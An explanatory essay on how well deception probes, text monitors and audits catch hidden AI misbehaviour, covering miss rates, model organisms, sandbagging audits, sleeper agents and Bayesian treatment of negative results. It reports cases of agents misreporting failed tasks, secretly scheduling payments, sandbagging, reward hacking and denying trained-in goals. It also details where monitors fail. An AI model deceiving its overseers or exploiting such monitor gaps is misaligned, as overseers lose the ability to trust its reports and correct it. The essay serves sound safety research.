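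A threshold that passes this check can still fail on new kinds of input. Gao tested a probe meant to predict whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, would obey instructions that an attacker had planted in a tool's output. A threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% flagged 14 of the 75 harmless test cases (18.7%). If those cases had come from the same population as the ones used to set the threshold, a rate at least that high would occur in about one in 570 tests.

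The width of the confidence interval for a detector's miss rate depends mainly on the number of bad cases in the test. If a detector misses 5 of 100 lies, the 95% interval for its miss rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. If it misses 50 of 1,000, the interval is 3.7% to 6.5%. These intervals account only for chance variation in which lies were included in the test, not for wrong labels or kinds of lies that the test left out.

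### How a high AUROC can go with many misses

Research on deception probes often starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained probes on either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, where Llama 3.3 70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that gave 1% false positives on ordinary chat, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

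The team still judged this performance "insufficient as a robust defence against deception". The 1% false alarm rate applies to chat unrelated to deception. An honest report about a stock trade resembles a dishonest one much more than ordinary chat does, so it might raise more false alarms. At an AUROC of 0.96, an honest response outscores a deceptive one in 4% of pairs, and some of those honest responses may also have scored above the threshold.

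Later tests gave worse results. Cooney and colleagues cite Liars' Bench, a set of tests on which established lie detectors had near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. They also cite a study in which probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

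*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on agents that run errands in simulated apps. The tasks put the agents under pressure, for example by making a file unreadable. In one run, an agent that could not forward a return label wrote its own text file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the label. The team tested a probe for false claims on 332 runs by Gemini models. A judge model labeled 37 of the runs as containing a false claim. The probe's AUROC was 0.979.

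| False-positive rate per turn | Dishonest runs caught | Miss rate | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (18.9%) | 81% | 65–92% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (56.8%) | 43% | 27–61% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) | 0% | 0–9% |

An invented detector with the same AUROC shows how this can happen. It scores 10 lies and 1,000 harmless cases:

| Score | Lies | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
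| Above 0.9 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4 | 30 |
| Below 0.7 | 0 | 950 |

Every lie outscores at least 950 of the 1,000 harmless cases. If a lie and a harmless case in the same row are equally likely to have the higher score, the AUROC is 0.979. But a false-positive rate of 1% allows only ten false alarms, so the threshold has to be 0.9, and eight of the ten lies fall below it. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 catches six of the ten lies but doubles the false alarms. A lie that outscores 97% of harmless cases raises the AUROC almost as much as one that outscores all of them, but a detector limited to a 1% false-positive rate misses it.

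A detector with a higher AUROC can be less useful. Gao retrained a detector that predicts when a small Llama model will refuse a request, this time rewarding good performance only at low false-positive rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a threshold meant for 10% false positives, it caught 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, and its actual false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. The result is exploratory because Gao had already seen the test data, and a similar attempt with a 5% false-positive target made detection worse.

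In AgentDecept, Gemini models made the false claims, but Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, and probed that model's activations. Their figures therefore describe how one model represents another's false report. A probe on the model that wrote the report might miss more or fewer cases.

### What reviewers would face

A detector with a 1% false-positive rate can still raise far more false alarms than real ones, because harmless steps vastly outnumber bad ones on a busy platform. Suppose agents take a million steps, 100 of which are bad, and a detector flags 1% of harmless steps and 19% of bad ones. It catches 19 bad steps and misses 81. It also raises 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend about 835 hours finding those 19 steps. Lowering the threshold until the detector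 flagged 5% of harmless steps might catch all 100 bad ones, but it would raise almost 50,000 false alarms.

Companies may review far fewer alarms than that. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, a news report, describes a monitor that read tens of millions of coding runs inside OpenAI over about five months. It sent roughly 1,000 conversations to people for review, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. That is at most one run in 10,000. By Gao's rule, a developer would need about 30,000 independent harmless runs to set a threshold that limits a probe's false alarms to that rate. The probe's miss rate could then be much higher than at a 1% false-alarm rate.

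Measuring misses on real traffic is even harder, because nobody knows which unflagged runs were bad. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure its monitor's miss rate on open-ended use without more targeted tests. Researchers therefore have to create bad cases themselves.

### Agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues did this with agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else too. In one run, an agent that was meant to pay back the user's friends for a holiday also scheduled a $5,000 payment, labelled as resort fees, to another account. The team compared its probes with language models that read each agent's messages, actions and tool results but not its reasoning. On Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena scenarios,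 against 97.7% for the best text monitor. On a second set of scenarios, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

Those small gaps in AUROC correspond to large differences in how many bad steps each monitor catches at a false-positive rate of 1%. On BashArena, the probe caught 73% of the bad steps, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the text monitor with the AUROC of 97.6%, caught 35%. On SHADE-Arena, a probe of the same design also caught 73%, while Qwen3.5-397B caught 30% when it monitored its own transcripts. In both sets, the probe missed more than a quarter of the bad steps.

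The probes' advantage on SHADE-Arena depended on the agent and the threshold. The table gives the share of bad steps caught by the best of four probe designs and by GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that read the text.

| Agent | Best probe, 1% false positives | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1% | Best probe, 5% | GPT-6.1 Sol, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 0% | 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 0% | 78.9% | 84.8% |
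| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 65.1% | 89.2% | 92.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol scored zero twice because it gave more than 1% of the harmless steps the highest possible score, so no threshold could flag anything while keeping false alarms to 1%. Model providers' safety filters caused a similar problem. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to assess about half of the Qwen agent's bad steps and 5% of its harmless ones. The team counted each refusal as maximum suspicion, so Opus 5.5 had no usable threshold at 1% either. Some of the probes' lead at a 1% false-alarm rate therefore reflects coarse scores and blocked requests, and a text monitor with a finer scale and no filter might narrow it.

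Choosing the best probe after the test also overstates how well probes would work in practice. The design that caught the most bad steps on Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3 caught only 29% on Nemotron-3 Ultra, where a simple linear design did best. A developer who had chosen a design from the Qwen results would have missed 71% of the Nemotron agent's bad steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each threshold using the harmless steps of the test itself, so the false-positive rate was 1% by construction. If they had fixed the thresholds beforehand, the rate in a new environment could have been higher, as it was in Gao's test, or lower, with more misses.

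### Tokens, steps and episodes

A detector can produce a score for each token, each step or each episode (a complete run of an agent on one task). A token score can point a reviewer to a suspicious passage. The miss rate per step matters to a developer who wants to block individual actions. To claim that few episodes contain undetected sabotage, a developer needs the miss rate per episode, which cannot be calculated from the miss rate per step alone.

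For false alarms, Gao gives the relation between the rates. If a harmless episode offers n chances to raise an alarm, each with probability p, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a detector has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step, and the steps are independent, 40.1% of harmless ten-step episodes will raise at least one alarm. The steps are seldom independent, because an odd but harmless episode may set off many alarms. With a false-alarm rate of p per step and n steps per episode, the share of harmless episodes that raise an alarm can be anywhere from p, if the alarms all fall in as few episodes as possible, to n × p, if no episode has more than one. SHADE-Arena episodes by the Qwen agent averaged about 31 steps. At that length, a 1% rate per step could mean that anywhere from 1% to 31% of harmless episodes raise an alarm.

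AgentDecept reports catches per run but false positives per turn, and its runs averaged 16 turns. If the turns were independent, a 2% false positive rate per turn would flag about 28% of honest runs. The AUROC rules this out. Every flagged honest run scores higher than every missed dishonest run, and each such pair lowers the AUROC. The detector missed 16 dishonest runs, so flagging more than 14 honest runs would have brought the AUROC below 0.979. It therefore flagged at most 14 of the 295 honest runs, or about 5%. Either the false positives must have been concentrated in a few runs, or the turns used to set the threshold must have differed from those in the test.

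Misses can be clustered or scattered too. Suppose a probe misses 27% of bad steps, as on SHADE-Arena. If the misses are scattered, almost every sabotage episode with several bad steps will raise an alarm. If they are clustered, up to 27% of such episodes could pass without one. Hollinsworth and colleagues count every step after the first act of sabotage as bad, including ordinary work. A reviewer who saw an alarm on one of those later steps would know that something had gone wrong, but it might be too late to stop the payment.

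Gao's test with planted instructions is an extreme example of how much results can depend on whether a probe is scored by attempt or by case. The agent attempted each case up to ten times, as a system might if it retried failed tasks. Gao set the threshold using the highest score from each case's harmless attempts, since any one of them could trigger a false alarm. Scored by attempt, one version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.922. At the threshold meant for 5% false alarms per case, it missed all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be as low as 91%. The test was also two cases short of the minimum Gao had set in advance, and it covered one layer of one small model, so it is weak evidence of how often probes fail this badly.

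### What activations add to the text

A probe may detect only misbehaviour that is already plain from the transcript. To find out whether the internal signal helps, researchers need to compare the probe with a text-only monitor that has the same information at the same moment. Gao made this comparison at thresholds meant to give a 5% false positive rate.

| What the detector predicts | Caught using text | Caught using activations | Caught using both |
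|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a prompt involves high stakes | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% |
| Whether the model will refuse a request | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% |
| Whether an agent will obey planted instructions | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

Activations helped with the first two predictions but not with the one about the agent. The text monitor for high-stakes prompts used only the prompts' words, so a stronger text monitor might have closed some of the gap. The other two text monitors also used forecasts from a larger language model.

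Gao points out that a model's activations follow entirely from its weights and the text it has read. A perfect reader of that text, with unlimited computing power and knowledge of the weights, could therefore do at least as well as any probe. Real text monitors are far from perfect, so when a probe outperforms one, the result applies only to that monitor. In the FAR.AI experiment, two models issue the same denial, and the text monitor fails because the difference between them is in their weights.

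*Doomed from the Start* (2026) compares the two kinds of signal for a different purpose, stopping agents that will fail at their task. It fixes the target catch rate at 95% and measures how much each detector saves by ending doomed runs early. In one setting, a probe saved 41.6% and a monitor based on the agent's visible behaviour saved 9.9%. Adding the behavioural measurements to the probe did not improve the result, so the activations apparently already contained that information. But the behavioural monitor used only a few simple measurements, and a language model reading the whole transcript might have done better.

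The two monitors should also have the same information. In the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, the text monitors did not see the system prompt that gave the agent its hidden task. If a probe reads activations computed with that prompt, some of its advantage may come from the extra information. The probes were also trained on about 150,000 labelled transcripts, while the text monitors had only written instructions.

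Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, controlled for training by using the same kind of monitor throughout. Each monitor was a small set of extra weights attached to a model and trained to answer a question about what the model had just done. In one task, a user asked the model whether they had behaved badly and hinted at the answer they wanted, and the monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's reply. One monitor used the model's original computations, while others used the same model's computations on an altered version of the conversation, such as a paraphrase or the same words packed into a single message.

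Across four models, monitors that used the original computations had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and those that used the repackaged text had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.97. The largest gain over the strongest alternative was 0.014. A monitor could therefore get most of the signal by having the same model reread the conversation. The original computations helped more when paraphrasing the input changed what the model did. A developer comparing the two approaches would want to count misses in those cases separately, at the threshold intended for use, because a small difference in average AUROC could hide a large difference in them.

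## Testing on models with known hidden behaviour

Anyone reading an agent's log can label a step such as scheduling a secret payment as bad, but the text alone doesn't show whether a denial such as "I have no hidden goal" is a lie. The same words can be true from one model and a lie from another, as in the FAR.AI experiment with two models. To count how many of these lies a detector misses, researchers need to know what the model is hiding. The most direct way is to train the hidden behaviour into it, which makes it a "model organism". How much a developer can learn from such a test depends on how the researchers made the organism and how closely its fault resembles an unplanned one.

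### Making a model organism

Cooney and colleagues made 13 organisms by training seven hidden behaviours into two versions of Qwen. They dropped one of the 14 combinations because the model did not lie consistently. One organism secretly assumes that the user is a woman. To make it, the team wrote a system prompt that described this behaviour and told Qwen to deny it when asked. Another model wrote roughly 2,000 questions, some meant to bring out the behaviour and others to show its limits, and the team added ordinary trivia questions to keep Qwen's other behaviour normal. Qwen answered them all with the system prompt in place, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections. The team then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned Qwen on the answers, so that it learned to behave as if the prompt were still there.

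When the finished model translates a sentence such as "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses feminine endings and writes in its reasoning that the user is female. If someone asks whether it believes the user is male or female, it replies that it has no information.

A model could learn to give that denial by reflex, without believing anything about the user. The team therefore discarded training answers whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. It also tested some of the organisms on new questions where the belief mattered only indirectly. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of cases on the older version of Qwen and 78% on the newer one. Another organism, which does badly on maths questions in English, reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

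Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that these checks have a built-in limit. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only verify models that reveal the belief somewhere, in this case in their written reasoning. A model that hid its belief everywhere would fail the checks and be left out of the test set.

### Running a blind audit

Researchers who know which model is faulty can keep adjusting a detector until it gives the right answer. In a blind audit, the people using the detector don't know which model is faulty. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind audit in which a red team fine-tuned five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on tests. A blue team of three or four people received the models and their test scores and had to work out which ones were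 sandbagging.

The red team had to be able to prove each fault. A sandbagging model had to score at least ten percentage points higher on some test when the prompt contained a password, which showed that it had been withholding an ability. An honest model was allowed to have harmless habits that looked suspicious, but it could not lose more than five points through fine-tuning.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models. To win outright, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to every honest model. A referee also had to find its evidence clear enough.

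The blue team lost. In the first phase it classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three honest models and missing one of the two sandbaggers. Its probes indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests and were more informative than the transcripts. But the harmless habits also caused false alarms, and the team found the readings hard to trust. In the second phase, the team found the sandbagger it had missed, because training on a single worked example sharply raised that model's scores, but it still classified only two of the five models correctly.

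Other audits have gone better. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier game in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. One blue team and a handful of models are too few to estimate a miss rate, but a blind audit tests whether people who don't know the answer can act on the readings, which an AUROC does not measure.

### Sleeper agents

An older result on model organisms looked far more encouraging. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic described detectors for models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert security holes when the year was 2024.

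The researchers built a probe from just two short exchanges. In both, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the reply is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation to get a direction. The probe scores a new prompt by how far the activation at the prompt's last token lies along that direction, so the score is available before the model writes anything. Neither exchange contains anything about years or code, yet the probe separated the prompts that would trigger bad code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%.

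The team then checked whether the result was suspiciously good. On the original model, without the hidden behaviour, the same method separated nothing, as expected. But on the model with the hidden behaviour, even pairs built from questions with an obvious factual answer, unrelated to danger, produced AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions did badly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Many different directions could detect coming misbehaviour because it greatly changed the model's activations. Almost halfway through the layers, this change was the main source of variation in the model's activations on coding questions.

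Anthropic warned that this difference might be an artefact of how it had inserted the behaviour, and that nobody knew whether a model that became deceptive naturally would have it. Later work supported this warning. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they came from. They ran each pair on 10,000 passages of random web text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

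The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the passages had nothing to do with it. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the differences translated into words such as "culinary". An AI investigator with these readings was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of the training than one that could only chat with the models. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model whose training examples all share a theme learns to lean towards that theme all the time. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, so a fault that a model picked up during broad training might not leave a trace at all.

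### Lies about hidden goals

Cooney and colleagues tested detectors on their model organisms and, for comparison, on models prompted to lie. One detector was the linear probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. While replicating that work, Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the probe's threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses the probe caught to 73.2%. For their own Did-You-Lie probe, they ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read the activation at its answer. A third detector uses no activations and instead classifies the model's probabilities for each answer to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

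The table gives medians. Guessing would score 0.5 on either measure.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the models trained to lie, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an unfair advantage because the team had selected training answers whose reasoning revealed the model's belief. Cooney and colleagues concluded that lie detectors might still contribute to a wider audit but could not support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

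Hollinsworth and colleagues were more optimistic after testing seven of the same organisms and their own Bird Labs model, which steers business customers to a fictional cloud company. They asked each model about its hidden goal and about goals it did not have, so that some denials were lies and others were honest. They removed the model's reasoning from the transcript and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" before applying the probe. The last column of the table comes from a second test, in which the transcript also contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

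| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false positives | AUROC with an example in the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs to business customers | 99.7% | 94% | 100% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 93.5% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Gives Anthropic researchers only praise | 91.3% | 42% | 98.7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 91.3% | 37% | 98.8% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 90.4% | 17% | 95.9% |
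| Assumes the user is a man | 83.0% | 25% | 87.6% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 80.6% | 48% | 92.7% |
| Does badly at maths in English | 62.6% | 5% | 92.7% |

The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models. But at the threshold used, the median share of lies it caught was 40%, and it missed more than half of the lies from six of the eight.

The probe was also no better overall than a simpler check, in which the team asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". This check caught a median of 39% of the lies and had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The organisms had learned to deny their goals, but apparently not to claim with equal confidence that those denials were true.

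On the maths organism, the probe caught 13 of 282 lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this model may not believe it has a hidden goal when asked without context. In its reasoning, it tends to write that it is "trained to underperform", whereas the gender organisms write that they know the user's gender. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, caught only 6% of the lies. When the transcript included a maths question that the organism had answered wrongly, the probe's AUROC rose from 63% to 93%.

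That rise fits the explanation but does not prove it. In the second test, only the transcripts ending in lies contained an example of the hidden behaviour, so the probe may have been responding partly to the earlier wrong answer. Even if the explanation is right and the denials were sincere, the model was still sandbagging. A lie detector could have worked correctly and raised no alarm while a developer released a model that was hiding its ability at maths.

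The Bird Labs organism raises a similar problem, because its probe flagged only 2% of the same denials when the model made them to free users. The system prompts for business customers and free users differ by one line, but in tests the model recommended Bird Labs on 158 of 159 questions about computer chips with the business prompt and on none of 159 with the free-user prompt. This fits the suggestion that the denials to free users were sincere. But the probe still scored those denials higher than honest answers in 75% of pairs, so the goal may still be weakly present, or the probe may react to any question about Bird Labs.

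### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams measured success. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set using ordinary chat, while AUROC does not. At a strict threshold, the teams' results are much closer than their conclusions suggest. Hollinsworth and colleagues caught a median of 40% of lies at the 2% false-positive rate, which gives a balanced accuracy of (40% + 98%)/2, or 69%, compared with 65% for the Did-You-Lie probe. The comparison is rough because the teams used different questions.

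The newer probes rank lies better. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with the older Did-You-Lie probe on similar lies and control questions, and found a median AUROC of 0.94 for theirs and 0.75 for the older one. The transcripts still included the models' reasoning, which gave away the goal. A linear probe trained on the same data as the newer probe, but reading only one layer, reached 0.86 at its best layer. The newer probe's more flexible design, which covers six layers and many tokens, therefore accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The rest comes from differences that the team did not separate, including the training data. On the maths organism, the newer probe did slightly worse than the older one.

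The size of the training set may matter more than its variety. In a separate test on agents, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the number of training transcripts fixed and varied how many of the dataset's 28 families they came from. With 15,000 transcripts or more, varying the number of families changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015.

### How the fault went in

In both studies, the researchers asked about a specific goal. A developer auditing a new model would not know what to ask. AuditBench tests whether an AI investigator can find a hidden behaviour without a hint.

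Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. The team then trained each version not to confess, either by having it imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or by also penalising confessions. There were 56 models in total, one for each combination of behaviour, teaching method and method of discouraging confession.

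The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden fault, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using internal signals. It had the model continue a varied set of openings, written by a helper model, as raw text outside the usual chat format. How useful the tools that read internal signals were depended on how the team had trained the fault into the model.

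| The model learned the behaviour from | Training against confession | Change in success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Almost none |
| Documents | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and penalties | Down 3.8 points |

An extra tool can reduce success by distracting the investigator. One tool that pushed the model's activations towards honesty led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator then pursued those. The investigator could also overlook good evidence. In a model that cheats by writing the expected test answers into its programs, a sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Some of these failures are therefore due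 more to the investigator than to the signal, and a more capable investigator might do better with the same readings.

Internal tools did help in some cases. On one model that was secretly sceptical of AI regulation, adding the sparse autoencoder raised the number of successful runs out of 16 from one to eight. Two of the text-based tools reached 15.

Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and imitation alone, but in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from conversations and penalties. A developer who validated an audit only on the easier models would expect it to miss about half of hidden behaviours, when it would miss nearly four fifths of those in the harder models. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing on many kinds of test model, because nobody knows which kind best resembles a future model with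 a real fault. For a developer who has to rely on an audit that finds nothing, the miss rate on the hardest kind is more useful than the average.

### From implanted faults to natural ones

The strongest evidence against generalising from model organisms comes from varying how a fault is trained into a model while keeping the behaviour the same. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each version of a quirk appeared about equally often. An investigator then tried to identify the quirk using an activation oracle.

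The oracle succeeded 41.1% of the time on average. The average was only 10.8% for versions in which the team had worked the quirk into data from a late stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a model might acquire a fault by accident. It was 16.3% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model that had it. Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that Minder and colleagues had found effective, did not reliably make quirks harder to find. Szablewski and colleagues also gave the oracle the difference between each model and a version without the quirk, which a developer auditing a new model may not have.

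Organisms can also be unrealistically hard to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that training a fault into a model often damages its other abilities. They examined 19 of the organisms from the Lottery project with the logit lens, which treats an activation from a middle layer as if it came from the last. Organisms that had kept more general knowledge tended to show their quirks more clearly (correlation 0.76). Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the organism's weights with those of the original model, which restores much of the lost ability but can weaken the fault. Since training in a fault can bias a test in either direction, a developer cannot correct for the bias by adding a fixed margin to the miss rate.

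Some detectors work on faults unlike those in their training data, which is good evidence that some of the signal is general. Anthropic's question pairs worked across several base models, triggers and kinds of misbehaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on false statements that contradicted the conversation or common knowledge, and the probes still ranked lies about hidden goals well in model organisms that another group had made. But researchers deliberately fine-tuned all of these models to have their faults, so the models could share an artefact that a natural fault would lack.

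*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied falsehoods that no researcher had implanted. Qwen models often give false answers to questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, because their developer trained them to censor these subjects. They sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which suggests they know the facts. The team trained linear probes on unrelated true statements, each paired with an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. On the smaller of two models, the probes detected falsehoods almost as well as asking the model to judge its own answer, and on the larger one they did worse.

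Hollinsworth and colleagues put the same 90 questions to six newer models. On all but the smallest, their probes had AUROCs of at least 98%. With a threshold set in advance on other data, their most flexible probe caught every false answer from Kimi K3 and raised no false alarms, but a simple linear probe caught only 17% of the false answers. The researchers kept only answers that a judge considered clearly deceptive or fully truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The answers they kept are probably the easiest cases, so the miss rate on ordinary half-truths could be much higher.

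Censorship is also only partly natural because the models' developers intended it, and anyone who knows the history can spot the falsehoods. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could supply faults that nobody wanted, such as reward hacking. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that a model that had learned to cheat in real coding environments used for training went on to fake good behaviour elsewhere.

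In such cases, developers can save copies of the model as training proceeds, including some from before the fault appeared. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses saved copies in this way, giving each one the same programming tasks and candidate solutions, some honest and some cheating. Probes then track whether the model represents a solution as correct, whether it expects the solution to earn a reward, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. Researchers take the readings at the end of the prompt, before the model answers, so the probes cannot simply detect a cheat that the model has just written. The same set-up could be used to test whether a detector trained on model organisms flags a natural fault as it begins to develop, or only once it is obvious.

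The labels in that study come from comparing the reward the model received with a more accurate measure of success, so they cover only cheating that that measure exposes. With natural cases, as with the model organisms of Cooney and colleagues, researchers can therefore score a detector only on faults they can find some other way.

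## Calculating what a negative reading shows

A developer who knows a detector's miss rate can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a model is bad when the detector raises no alarm. The calculation also requires the prior, which is the probability, before testing, that the model is bad.

### From a miss rate to a probability

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 lie about a hidden goal, so the prior is 10%. An audit gives each model one verdict, alarm or no alarm. Its false-positive rate is 1%, so it clears 891 of the 900 honest models. If its miss rate is 5%, it also clears five of the liars. Five of the 896 cleared models are therefore liars, or 0.56%. For a prior π, a miss rate m and a false-positive rate f, the formula is

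P(bad | no alarm) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f))

| Miss rate | Liars cleared | Honest models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is a liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 891 | 0.56% |
| 50% | 50 | 891 | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | 891 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the audit raises an alarm on 1% of lying models and 1% of honest models, so the lack of an alarm provides no evidence and the probability stays at the prior.

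The conclusion depends heavily on the prior, which is a judgement. With a miss rate of 5%, a negative reading divides the odds that a model is bad by about 20, whatever those odds were. Someone who started with a 50% probability that the model is bad ends at 4.8%, and someone who started at 1% ends at 0.05%. Their final estimates differ by a factor of more than 90, even if they agree on every measurement.

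The miss rate in this formula is the share of bad *models* that the audit clears. Most published figures are for missed lies or missed steps instead, and a model that often lies gives a detector many chances to catch it. AuditBench comes closer to measuring the share of models. Its investigator missed nearly four fifths of the hidden behaviours in the hardest models, and an audit with that miss rate would lower the probability that a model is bad only from 10% to 8%.

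### Doubt about the detector

Researchers measure miss rates on models whose faults they know, and they disagree about how well the results transfer to other models. A developer can put that doubt into the calculation. Suppose the developer is 80% confident that the detector works on the new model as it did in tests, with a miss rate of 5%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it does not transfer, in which case it misses 99%. The overall miss rate is

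0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 99% = 23.8%

and the probability that a cleared model is bad is 2.6%, nearly five times the earlier figure. Most of that comes from the doubt. Halving the measured miss rate to 2.5% would lower the answer only to 2.4%, whereas halving the doubt to 10% would lower it to 1.6%.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommend much the same approach for ordinary software. Engineers can estimate the probability that an assumption holds and use it in the calculation. To be cautious, they can suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false.

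A formula in the same paper suggests where a figure like 80% might come from. If a programming method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, the uses are independent, and nobody knew anything about the method beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By that formula, a detector that had transferred to all three of the new kinds of model it was tried on would have a 4/5, or 80%, probability of transferring to the next. Lowering the probability that a cleared model is bad from a prior of 10% to 0.1% would take 109 successes and no failures, even for a detector that never missed anything when it worked.

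Three model organisms from one laboratory would probably count as fewer than three independent trials. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that nobody had a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are, and there is no such measure for comparing a model organism with a model that has a natural fault. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a short essay, argues that researchers can build a deception probe without understanding the model's mechanisms but need that understanding to validate the probe.

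### Repeating the test and adding another

Suppose the developer repeats the audit with fresh prompts and again gets no alarm. If the detector works, the chance of missing a bad model twice is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%. If it does not transfer, the chance is 99% × 99%, or 98%. The second audit nearly rules out a chance miss by a working detector, which was already a small part of the problem, but does almost nothing to resolve the doubt about whether the detector transfers.

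| Negative readings from | Probability that the model is bad |
|---|---|
| One audit | 2.6% |
| Two audits with the same detector | 2.2% |
| Ten audits with the same detector | 2.2% |
| Two detectors, where the second has a 60% chance of not transferring if the first does not | 1.4% |
| Two detectors that transfer or fail independently | 0.64% |

No number of repeats can bring the figure below 2.17%. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that a working detector has an independent chance to detect misbehavior with each new set of prompts. Running the same prompts again would provide less evidence.

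A second detector helps to the extent that it fails on different models from the first. Both detectors in the table have the same miss rates and the same 20% chance of not transferring, so the last two rows differ only in how often the detectors fail together. If the second failed whenever the first did, the result would be 2.2%, no better than running the first one again.

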